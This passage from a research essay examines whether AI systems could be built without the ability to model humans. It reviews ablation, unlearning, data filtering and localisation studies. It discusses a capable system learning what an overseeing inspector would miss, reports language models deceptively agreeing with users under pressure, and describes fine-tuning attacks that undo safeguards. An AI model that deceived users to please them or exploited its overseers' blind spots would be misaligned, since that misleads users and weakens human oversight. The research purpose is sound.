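Even a system trained only on science would learn from material that people had chosen. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that puzzles carry information about their designers. For example, a talented student can solve an Olympiad problem within hours, and the answer is usually tidy. A system that practised on a million such problems could learn that an ugly answer is probably wrong. Learning this would raise its score, but would also give it a small implicit human model, because it would be predicting what problem setters tend to like.

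Developers can remove some of these traces by having a computer generate the problems. The theorems in AlphaGeometry's training data came from random diagrams, so they mostly lack the symmetry that people find attractive. The system still used concepts such as centroids and midpoints, which people had decided were worth naming.

One reader of the 2019 post thought this sort of leak was generally impossible to avoid, because practically every useful way of dividing up the world is implicitly human, except perhaps quantum field theory. The reader's example was penalising an AI system for side effects. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room also moves trillions of air molecules, and a measure of side effects has to count the vase and ignore the air. Designers make that choice according to what people care about, even if the code never mentions humans.

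Another reader doubted that developers would notice all the human influence they had put into a system. People choose the hardware, the algorithms and the data, and they easily mistake a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world. The reader thought developers were more likely to overlook human traces in a system than to build one without any, and that it would be better to build systems that remain safe when they pick up human influence.

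The reply in the comments was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every trace of humanity. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only fundamental physics is the wrong one, and researchers should go back to the reasons they were worried about human models. By that standard, most of the traces in the narrow systems look harmless, since neither a preference for tidy answers nor the idea of a centroid helps a system find out what a tired inspector will miss.

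The reader who had raised quantum field theory was not fully satisfied. They suggested that the theory could still serve as a benchmark, because each departure from it marks a place where information about people might enter and where a system might exploit a flawed measure. They also distinguished how much a system models people from how openly it does so. Developers who pushed hard to reduce the amount of modelling might end up with a competitive system that modelled people less, but in hidden ways that were harder to understand. The person who had replied accepted that such trade-offs were the central difficulty.

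How much the traces matter probably depends on how capable the system is. AlphaGeometry's network, with 151 million parameters, could hardly infer anything about the psychology of the people who listed its constructions. A much stronger system might infer a good deal from a million contest problems, such as how many steps people can keep in mind and which tricks they find surprising. The argument that the traces are harmless is therefore weaker for the very capable systems that the proposals are about than for existing ones.

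### Whether reasoning about agents is unavoidable

A system with no information about people might still learn to reason about agents in general. AlphaFold and AlphaGeometry did not need to reason about agents, because predicting protein structures and proving geometry theorems don't involve any. AlphaZero does have to predict an opponent, but only the opponent's moves in a board game.

Garrabrant worried that such reasoning may be "convergent", meaning that very different systems would all develop it because it helps with almost any hard problem. His example was a system that manages its own thinking. Deciding which line of thought deserves more effort is a little like being an agent that chooses actions to reach a goal. He thought a system might be able to do this without representing itself as an agent, and that this might be enough for powerful work, but he said he was confused about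 what the parts of agency are. He thought many safety plans would fail if some of those parts are unavoidable.

AlphaProof offers modest evidence that a system can be capable without modelling people. Its network estimates how much of a proof remains, and these estimates direct its search, which requires no model of any agent. But its designers wrote the search procedure, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the system solves problems within a fixed library of concepts. Research mathematics also involves inventing new concepts and judging which are interesting, and they regard mathematical taste as an open research question. A system that planned its own research over months would have to organise its thinking far more freely, and nobody has shown that it could do so without learning to reason about agents.

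In some subjects, such as animal behaviour and computer security, the issue is hard to avoid from the start because a system would have to predict what an animal or an attacker will do next. Developers could leave out those subjects, as they could psychology, but each omission would narrow the range of work the system could do. A system confined to proteins, materials and pure mathematics could still be extremely useful, and the evidence for capability without human models is strongest in these fields.

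## Whether human modelling is a separate part of a trained network

The strongest general-purpose systems learned from human text, so a developer who wants one that can't model humans might start with an ordinary language model and remove that ability. This would be fairly easy if a separate part of the network handled reasoning about people. The human brain gives some reason to hope that one does. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, describe decades of brain imaging in which two regions stand out when people reason about mental states. One of them responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs.

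A language model's design doesn't require a separate region for modelling humans. Several teams have looked for one, and most of what they found suggests that reasoning about beliefs uses the same parts of the network as other abilities.

### Finding an ability with pairs of stories

The search method comes from neuroscience. Researchers give a network two sets of stories that are as alike as possible, except that only one set calls for the ability in question. Tsvilodub and colleagues used false-belief stories, including the one about Tom, whose keys are moved from a bowl to a drawer while he is out running. One of the controls for that story concerns a bus schedule. A transit agency printed the schedule last month and yesterday moved Route 9 an hour later, but the old paper copies are still in circulation. The network is asked whether Route 9 departs earlier or later on the printed schedule.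 Both stories require keeping outdated information apart from the facts, but only in Tom's story is the outdated information a person's belief.

Each layer of a network passes on a long list of numbers, and each position in the list is a unit. Researchers record every unit just before the network answers and select those whose activity differs most between the two kinds of story. They then ablate the selected units, which means setting them to zero, and test the network again. If the network relies on these units for theory of mind, ablating them should lower theory-of-mind scores more than ablating the same number of other units does, and should not affect unrelated abilities.

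Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using ten stories of each kind. Cutting the 1% of units that stood out most did not harm theory of mind significantly more than cutting random units or the least responsive ones. The researchers also selected units by comparing hard sums with easy sums. Cutting these arithmetic units did more damage on all three theory-of-mind tests than cutting the supposed theory-of-mind units.

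Twenty stories may have been too few. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,400, modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies, to test whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with the understanding of implied meaning. For example, when someone stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding says "Great, we'll be early", a listener has to work out that the speaker thinks the opposite.

The researchers first compared the behaviour of 48 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on theory of mind tended to do well on implied meaning. The correlation was 0.68, so either score accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation must reflect general ability, since larger models did better at both. But theory-of-mind scores predicted the understanding of implied meaning better than scores on grammar and simple inference did, even after the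 researchers controlled for each model's size and type of training.

They then ablated 20 of the models, using eight ways of selecting units and never cutting more than 1%. On average, the cuts harmed both theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning, with no credible loss on the grammar and inference tests. These findings are only part of the result, but on their own they would be encouraging for anyone hoping to remove theory of mind.

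### How much of the damage was specific

Removing any part of a network can reduce its performance, so the comparison with control units matters most. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated these losses with a statistical model.

| Ability | Loss from cutting the selected units | Extra loss compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Understanding implied meaning | 0.30 | 0.07 |

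If the scale is logistic, as is usual for this kind of model, a loss of 0.25 would lower a network's accuracy from 70% to about 65%, and a loss of 0.06 would lower it from 70% to about 69%. Roughly three quarters of the damage therefore also appeared when the researchers cut units that had hardly responded to the difference between the stories.

Only three of the eight selections produced the extra loss. The largest effect came from stories about games with money. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One question is what Ben believes about Nora's offer, and the control question is how much money he now has. This is an unusually close match because both questions are about the same story. But cutting the units selected with these stories was also the only cut that credibly harmed grammar and inference.

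The results from the other seven selections don't prove that language ability was unharmed. The average loss on grammar and inference was 0.13, with a plausible range from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.35. A loss of 0.35 would be larger than the estimated loss on theory of mind. The researchers had also predicted a larger loss on implied meaning than on grammar and inference, but it was not credibly larger.

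### Keeping track of objects

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models two further tests. In one, a model read a description of several boxes and had to complete a statement about what a particular box contained. The cuts generally reduced performance on this test about as much as on theory of mind. For most of the selections, including the three that had produced the extra loss on theory of mind, performance fell most on the box test. The cuts reduced performance less consistently on the other test, which involved analogies.

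This makes sense, because a model that loses track of the keys can hardly work out where Tom thinks they are. But it is a serious problem for the plan to remove human models and keep scientific ability. A chemist has to remember which flask holds the acid after several transfers, and a mathematician has to remember which assumptions still hold halfway through a proof. A system without this ability would be of little use for the work STEM AI is meant to do. The researchers tested boxes, not chemistry, so we can only guess how much scientific ability would suffer, but it would be surprising if it didn't suffer at all.

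They call their evidence "suggestive" and acknowledge that ablation gives only a coarse picture. Silencing units in another way, or silencing more or fewer of them, might change the results. Nobody has checked the new stories using human brain scans, and the models could have seen some of the older tests in training. Many of the tests also concern false beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether such tests measure theory of mind at all.

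### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues used a finer method than switching units off. They copied activity from one prompt into another and observed how the model's answer changed. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, and studied its 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Besides stories about beliefs and photographs, they used short Python programs. If `a` is a list of values, the instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps the old values when `a` changes. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. The separate copy goes out of date as Tom's belief does, but the program doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

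For each head, the researchers took two prompts that differed in whether the stored information was out of date. They copied the head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. Mostly the same heads affected the answer in all three settings. The heads' effects for beliefs correlated at about 0.90 with their effects for code and 0.76 with their effects for photographs. A mostly different set of heads, in later layers, then retrieved the answer.

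They also took the average difference in activity between outdated and current photographs and added it to 22 heads they had identified using belief stories. This moved the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the difference from the belief stories did (23.2 against 20.9, in the model's internal scores). The difference from the programs had three quarters of the effect. In the other direction, the belief signal had only 36% of the code signal's effect on code, so the sharing isn't complete.

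If these heads work as they appear to, a developer who removed them to stop a model from reasoning about false beliefs would also make it worse at following a program. The result may also help explain why comparing belief stories with photograph stories picks out so little. If the same heads handle both kinds of story, subtracting the results for one from the results for the other hides the heads that contribute most. Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, on simple stories built from three templates, and leave open whether other circuits deal specifically with beliefs.

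A narrower part of human modelling does seem to be separable. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that a model stores both colours in the same kind of "slot", which doesn't distinguish a believed colour from a real one. A separate "router", active at the point of the question, selects which colour the model reports. When they removed the belief router from one model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. Removing a random part of the same size did not affect its accuracy.

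This is the best evidence so far that part of theory of mind is separable. But in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues report that the same kind of router also handles fiction, the past and hypothetical situations. In three smaller models, a piece they trained to control one of these also controlled the others, far better than a random piece did. They conclude that belief is "not specially separated". Working out what would happen if a magnet were twice as strong requires keeping the imagined strength apart from the real one. Removing the belief router could therefore damage this kind of hypothetical reasoning too, although the two papers studied different models.

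### A tiny cut with wide effects

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small change to each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, would increase its errors on false-belief tasks. Of the parameters important for these tasks, they excluded those also important for predicting ordinary web text and replaced the rest with an average value. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in August 2025.

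Altering as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially lowered theory-of-mind scores. Random changes on the same scale had almost no effect. The table shows four of the 15 models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Theory-of-mind score before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
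| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| The same Qwen model, trained to follow instructions | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Wu and colleagues tried many sizes of cut and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, so the table probably overstates the typical effect. Scores also fell on stories in which the character's belief is true. In one control story, Linda finds James's keys in a drawer and leaves them there, so James's belief about where they are is true. Llama 3's score on stories of this kind fell from 63% to 50.5%.

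The altered models also became worse at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones, and most did worse on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Performance fell most on moral scenarios and logical fallacies, while it fell little or even improved on high-school mathematics and factual recall. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants a system that is good at mathematics but poor at understanding people, though such a system would also need to recognise logical fallacies.

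The side effects probably occur because most of these models use a method called rotary encoding to represent word order, and the sensitive parameters are concentrated where that method has its strongest effect. Jamba represents word order differently, and Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters that lowered its theory-of-mind scores. The sensitive parameters in the other models therefore seem to support something that theory of mind and other abilities depend on, rather than theory of mind alone.

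### Other kinds of human model

These experiments all look for theory of mind, mostly the ability to follow a false belief about where something is or what it looks like. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested emotions, intentions and desires. None of the teams tried to find and remove a model's ability to predict behaviour statistically, its knowledge of psychology or anything it had learned about its overseers. A network without a belief router might still be very good at predicting which email will make a customer renew a subscription. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 persuaded people even though it had failed to plan around the hidden beliefs of a simple program.

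The language models in these experiments had at most 72 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Abilities might be more clearly separated in larger networks, although Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible sign of this when they compared models of different sizes.

A model can also treat something as having a mind, whether or not it can reason about what that mind believes. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether the two go together. Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, and the researchers worried that this might also make them worse at understanding people. They altered the internal activity of three small models to undo part of their safety training, then asked them how far various things have minds. They extended the work in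 *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), which gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Rated by the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 |

The change for humans was not statistically significant. Theory-of-mind scores barely changed, falling by 1.4 percentage points on one test and rising by 0.2 on another. A second intervention, which made the models claim to be conscious, raised their self-ratings to 7.04 and again had no significant effect on theory of mind.

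This separation is of little use to someone who wants to keep an AI from modelling humans. A developer could train a chatbot to deny that machines, animals and oceans have minds, and it would predict what people believe just as well as before. The experiments didn't produce a model that treated people as mindless, and even such a model might predict them well.

But Kim and colleagues report that this separation was absent when they began. At that time, suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory-of-mind scores in every model they studied, and this changed as developers released new versions. They regard the change as an engineering achievement. If they are right, training can separate abilities that were once linked, and today's networks may lack a removable part for modelling humans partly because nobody has trained them to have one.

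## Keeping the ability out or taking it away

Even if an ordinary language model has no separate part for modelling humans, a developer can try to get rid of the ability. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge. Data filtering removes the relevant text before training starts. Localisation, a newer method, makes a network store one subject in its own set of parameters, and the developer then deletes them.

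Researchers have tested these methods mostly on biology, medicine and, in one case, Spanish. Biology and medicine stand in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Each experiment has a forget domain, the subject the researchers want to remove, and a retain domain, what they want to keep. None tried to remove the ability to model humans.

### Unlearning a finished model

A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer collects some texts about the forget domain and some ordinary texts, then trains the model further. This training pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern when the text is about the forget domain, and keeps it close to its original state when the text is ordinary. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the quantity that training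 makes smaller as

F + αR,

where F is the distance from the random pattern on the forget domain, R is how far the activity on ordinary text has drifted, and α sets how much the drift counts. If α is too low, the model loses general ability. If it is too high, the model forgets very little.

A model treated this way can seem ignorant of the subject, but a little fine-tuning (further training) on that subject usually brings the knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer.

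The general reason seems to be that unlearning mostly changes how a network uses its knowledge. Pre-training builds up that knowledge over billions of words. Unlearning is brief by comparison, and a small change that blocks the route from the knowledge to the answer can often stop the unwanted answers. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. If the knowledge remains, restoring the answers only requires a new route to it.

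*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, therefore sorts the methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects. Suppression might be enough for a chatbot that should not give out a private address, but it is a poor basis for trusting a very capable system that is supposed to know nothing about its overseers, because the knowledge could come back.

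### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning specialist biology related to biological threats. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered this material out of the training data. They first had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A program then searched the training data and kept every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, or about 92% of the documents. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones, such as an ordinary article that mentions pathogens.

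The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For both of their main filtered models, they used only the keyword list to filter the bulk of the pre-training data, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For one of the models, they also used the classifier in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

It was hard to test whether the filtered models lacked this knowledge, because a model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without it. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general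 knowledge was about as good as an unfiltered model's.

They then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of specialist biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either. But training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method applied after the initial training that scrambles a network's activity when the forbidden subject comes up.

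Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were trained on, and the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The specialist documents and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering did not stop the models from using biology they had never learned when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, though no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

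A company that connects a filtered model to a search engine may therefore restore much of the information it removed. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers systems with memory and tools, concludes that testing the model alone can't establish that information is gone from such a system, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

### Whole documents or single tokens

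Discarding a whole document can waste a lot of useful text. For example, an article about growing vegetables without soil might mention salmonella in one clause. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing documents with removing single tokens. They tried to train models that knew no medicine but still knew biology, which is difficult because the two subjects overlap so much.

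The classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can mean one that infects people or one that infects computers. In one version of the filtering, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

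The researchers describe the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model took C units of computation to train, and that an unfiltered model needs only C′ units to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is then

C / C′.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, models trained on data with medical documents filtered out needed about 30 times as much training time as unfiltered models on the same machines to become equally good at medical text. When tokens were replaced with the marker instead, models needed more than 7,000 times as much.

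This doesn't mean that the filtered model was 7,000 times worse at medicine, because models improve slowly as computation increases. If each doubling of computation cut a model's error on medical text by 5%, for example, a 7,000-fold increase (almost 13 doublings) would roughly halve the error (0.95^12.8 ≈ 0.52). The slowdown also doesn't measure how much computation it would take to teach the filtered model medicine later, since that training would build on everything else the model had learned.

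The loss of ability was still large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. When another language model graded answers to common health questions for correctness, the token-filtered models scored at most a tenth as high as the unfiltered model. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

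The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest models tested were tiny by 2026 standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful in the prompt.

Their results also depended heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when the researchers added more random errors. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but this also makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

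### Building a removable part

A developer can also train a network to keep one subject in a removable part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper from December of that year, tried this with Spanish and with biology. They reserved a small share of each layer of a network for the forget domain, and then treated the training text in different ways depending on its label:

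- When the text clearly belonged to the forget domain, only the reserved parameters could change.
- When the text clearly belonged to the retain domain, the reserved parameters were off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- When the label was uncertain, the whole network trained normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. This is a kind of ablation, but they had arranged in advance for the knowledge to be in the part they removed.

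The main advantage of localisation is that it tolerates missed labels. If a filter misses a document, the model can learn everything in it. But the reserved parameters are already good at the forget domain, so a missed document tends to change them more than the rest of the network.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be removed. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed at 2% or below even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

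They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared localisation with a weak filter, which dropped articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, the localised model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

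Localisation also lets a developer produce two models from one training run. Trusted medical researchers could use the complete model, and the public could use the version without the reserved parameters.

### Making a subject harder to relearn

Filtering only withholds text, so a model may still pick up part of the subject from what remains. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression. They removed the most medical 20% of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made it worse at predicting that text. The model learned everything else as usual.

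They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how much text this took for their largest model, which had 1.03 billion parameters, and the results of the same kind of test on the Wikipedia model.

| Study | Method | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | RMU | 13 million |
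| | Weak filter | 85 million |
| | Strict filter | 92 million |
| | Localisation | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| | DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen or twenty books' worth of text, or 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Every method in the table eventually failed. After a longer attack, the models trained with DETER and with token filtering were about equally good at medical questions.

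The two studies' absolute figures aren't comparable. A model that has never seen medical papers can improve quickly by getting used to how they are written, which may explain why Glarou and Jaggi needed so little text. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions, which better indicate whether a model has learned the subject. Within each study, though, the methods used during pre-training generally held up better than RMU. This is fairly good evidence that keeping factual knowledge out of a model is easier than removing it afterwards.

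### From facts to people

Specialist biology is relatively easy to filter out because most documents contain hardly any of it. Nearly all text, however, reveals something about what people believe or want. A laboratory report records which result surprised the researchers, and a recipe is written for a cook who is afraid of burning the onions. If a developer discarded every document from which a model could learn such things, very little would be left.

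Token filtering would not help much. No word in "She waited until he had left before opening the letter" refers to a thought or a wish, but the sentence suggests that she wanted to hide something. A filter could delete the whole sentence, but stories, news reports and emails consist largely of sentences like it.

Localisation would have a similar problem, because although it tolerates missed labels, it still needs some text that clearly belongs to the retain domain. Computer-generated proofs might qualify, but most prose would not. If a developer treated all prose as part of the forget domain, the part of the model reserved for that domain would probably contain the model's command of language too.

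Studies of how models acquire theory of mind also suggest that it doesn't come from a small set of documents. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) tested two families of models at successive stages of training. The models did better than chance on false-belief tasks only if they were large enough and had been trained on enough text, and they reached that level fairly late in pre-training. One would expect this pattern if the ability built up gradually from a great deal of text, though it doesn't prove that it did.

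Some of the evidence models use is in very common words, such as "thinks". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of 41 open models. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the story said what he "thinks" than when it said where he looks. This effect was no larger in people than in some of the models, so the statistics of ordinary language could in principle account for it. People were more sensitive than the models to what the character actually knows, so language statistics could not fully account for that sensitivity.

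*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) repeats an earlier suggestion to train language models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", and then compare their theory of mind. No one appears to have published such an experiment, or to have used filtering, unlearning or localisation to remove theory of mind, persuasive skill or knowledge of psychology from a language model. How well these methods work on the ability to model humans therefore has to be inferred from results on other subjects.

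### French from English pages

A model can learn unintended skills from scraps of its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, was trained on English pages but picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them. One page, for example, included "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

Someone who had checked the language of each page would have concluded that the model had almost no French to learn from. Token filtering could have removed the French phrases, because French words are easy to recognise. The fragments of text that teach a model how people behave are much harder to recognise and far more numerous.

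Text can also make a model better at a subject without containing any knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looked for medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove whatever made the model better at medicine. These are mostly the same text, but some text that improves the model's medical ability contains no medical knowledge, so the filter misses it. A filter for human modelling could miss a lot of text this way. A model might learn from thousands of chess games which moves people overlook when they are short of time, and apply the same lesson to an inspector with a deadline.

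Filtered models can also detect that a subject is unfamiliar. In the medical experiment, a simple test of the models' internal activity distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. When the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. This helps developers who want a model to decline such questions, but for a very capable system, identifying the missing subject might be a first step towards learning it.

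### How a human model could come back

In the biology experiments, an attacker had to find specialist text and train the model on it. The ability to model humans might return without an attacker, through the normal training of an assistant. Rivière and Jones found that post-training improved theory of mind most in the condition that tests it best, where the character has a false belief and the question doesn't use a word like "thinks". A developer who filtered only the pre-training data could therefore restore part of the ability during post-training. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so their results don't show how much of the filtering's effect would survive that stage.

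Conversations would also supply the missing information. The biology models could answer questions about research they had never seen when the prompt included an abstract. A person who writes "my boss will be furious if this is late again" has likewise told the system what somebody wants and fears. A developer could keep biology papers out of the prompt, but users can hardly ask for help without revealing something about themselves. A model that had never learned how people behave might make poor use of such remarks, but nobody has trained a capable model of this kind to find out how poor.

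### Knowledge, skills and habits

O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering had worked for biology when other researchers had found it unreliable for toxic language. After ordinary safety training, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. One explanation is that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to propensities, such as a tendency to insult people, which require no precise knowledge. They expect filtering to work for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits their results and those of the earlier studies.

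Human modelling doesn't fit neatly into either group. Textbook psychology consists of facts that a filter could find. Theory of mind is a skill rather than a propensity, because a model could have it and never use it. But like toxicity, theory of mind doesn't depend on a few specialist documents, which on this account makes filtering unreliable.

How well unlearning works seems to depend on the target too. Atil and colleagues tried to remove toxicity from four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxic output by only 2% or 3%. They then trained probes to find the pattern of activity that marked toxic text, and it differed greatly from layer to layer. A new method that acted on nine layers at once reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

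Even this success was partial, because their method for dangerous knowledge failed on one of the four models, Llama 3.1, where it scored zero on a measure that combines forgetting with retained ability. Toxicity was the only social behaviour they tested, and human modelling may be organised differently from both toxicity and dangerous knowledge. Different kinds of human modelling might also need different methods, since knowing what loss aversion means has little in common with guessing what an inspector has noticed.

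### Unlearning deception

The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of deception, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), which used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. One of them answered correctly that Concorde was assembled in Filton when asked a plain question, but agreed with the user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. The two models did this on 50% and 67% of the test questions.

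The researchers first trained each model to give, under pressure, the same answer and reasoning it had given without pressure. Deception fell to 2.5% in one model and 0.7% in the other, and scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But the models had learned to ignore the context of a question. Before the training, they kept 28 and 27 of the 30 secrets they were asked to keep, and afterwards each kept two. One model's compliance with the instruction "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%.

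A second method, PACT, avoided most of this damage. It trained the models to begin their reasoning by stating that they were under pressure and would not let it affect the answer, and it also trained them to follow harmless instructions. Deception again fell to 2.5% or less, and the two models kept 25 and 28 of the secrets.

The improvement was easy to undo. After ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers to new questions, both models deceived users at least as often as they had originally. Probes suggested that the models still detected the pressure, and that the training had mainly added an opposing signal in the later layers, which a few steps could cancel. Tang and Khanna could make a model withstand ten steps by simulating this fine-tuning during training, but this made the model even less sensitive to context.

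PACT leaves a model's ability to model humans intact, since the model still works out what the user would like to hear but doesn't say it. The first method came closer to removing the ability to model the user. Before it was applied, one model mentioned the user in almost all of its reasoning under pressure, and afterwards in only about a third. That model also stopped following harmless instructions, which suggests that attention to what people want is hard to remove selectively.

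### What datarails could remove

Skladany's proposed legal ban on training AI systems with research in behavioural economics and neuroscience would mostly withhold facts, so the experiments on biology and medicine are fairly relevant to it. A keyword list could find papers on the endowment effect (the tendency to value things more once one owns them) or on present bias (the tendency to put too much weight on immediate rewards). A classifier could then restore articles caught by mistake, such as ones about anchoring ships that matched a keyword for anchoring bias. The resulting model would probably know little textbook psychology, and even a clever prompt could not extract facts it had never learned.

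Skladany expects AI companies to object that it is nearly impossible to make existing chatbots unlearn this material, and he calls the objection a "smoke screen". He is right that companies can train new models without this material. The objection is stronger for existing models, because unlearning alone would probably suppress the knowledge without removing it.

Removing neuroscience would also do some damage to a model's knowledge of related subjects. Removing medicine slightly harmed knowledge of biology even when the researchers filtered single tokens, and neuroscience overlaps with medicine at least as much as biology does. Localisation might suit the exceptions Skladany would allow for medical research and education, since one training run could produce a version of the model with the banned material and one without it.

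A user could restore the material by pasting a chapter on loss aversion into the prompt or letting the chatbot look one up. A list of academic terms would also miss advertisements and other ordinary text that use these effects without naming them. To cover those, a law would have to ban text based on what a model could learn from it about influencing people, and nobody has built a filter that can recognise such text.

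## Checking that the ability is absent

A developer who filtered the training data or removed part of the network would still need to check whether the system could model people. Every proposal to withhold human models, from Arbital's genie to STEM AI, depends on such a check.

A few good predictions of what people will do can show that a system models humans, but to show that it doesn't, developers would have to rule out every question, prompt and situation in which the ability might appear. They can search for it by fine-tuning the system on the missing subject, which often brings back unlearned knowledge. They can also question the system, examine its internal activity, or try to measure how much information it holds about people.

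### Questions about false beliefs

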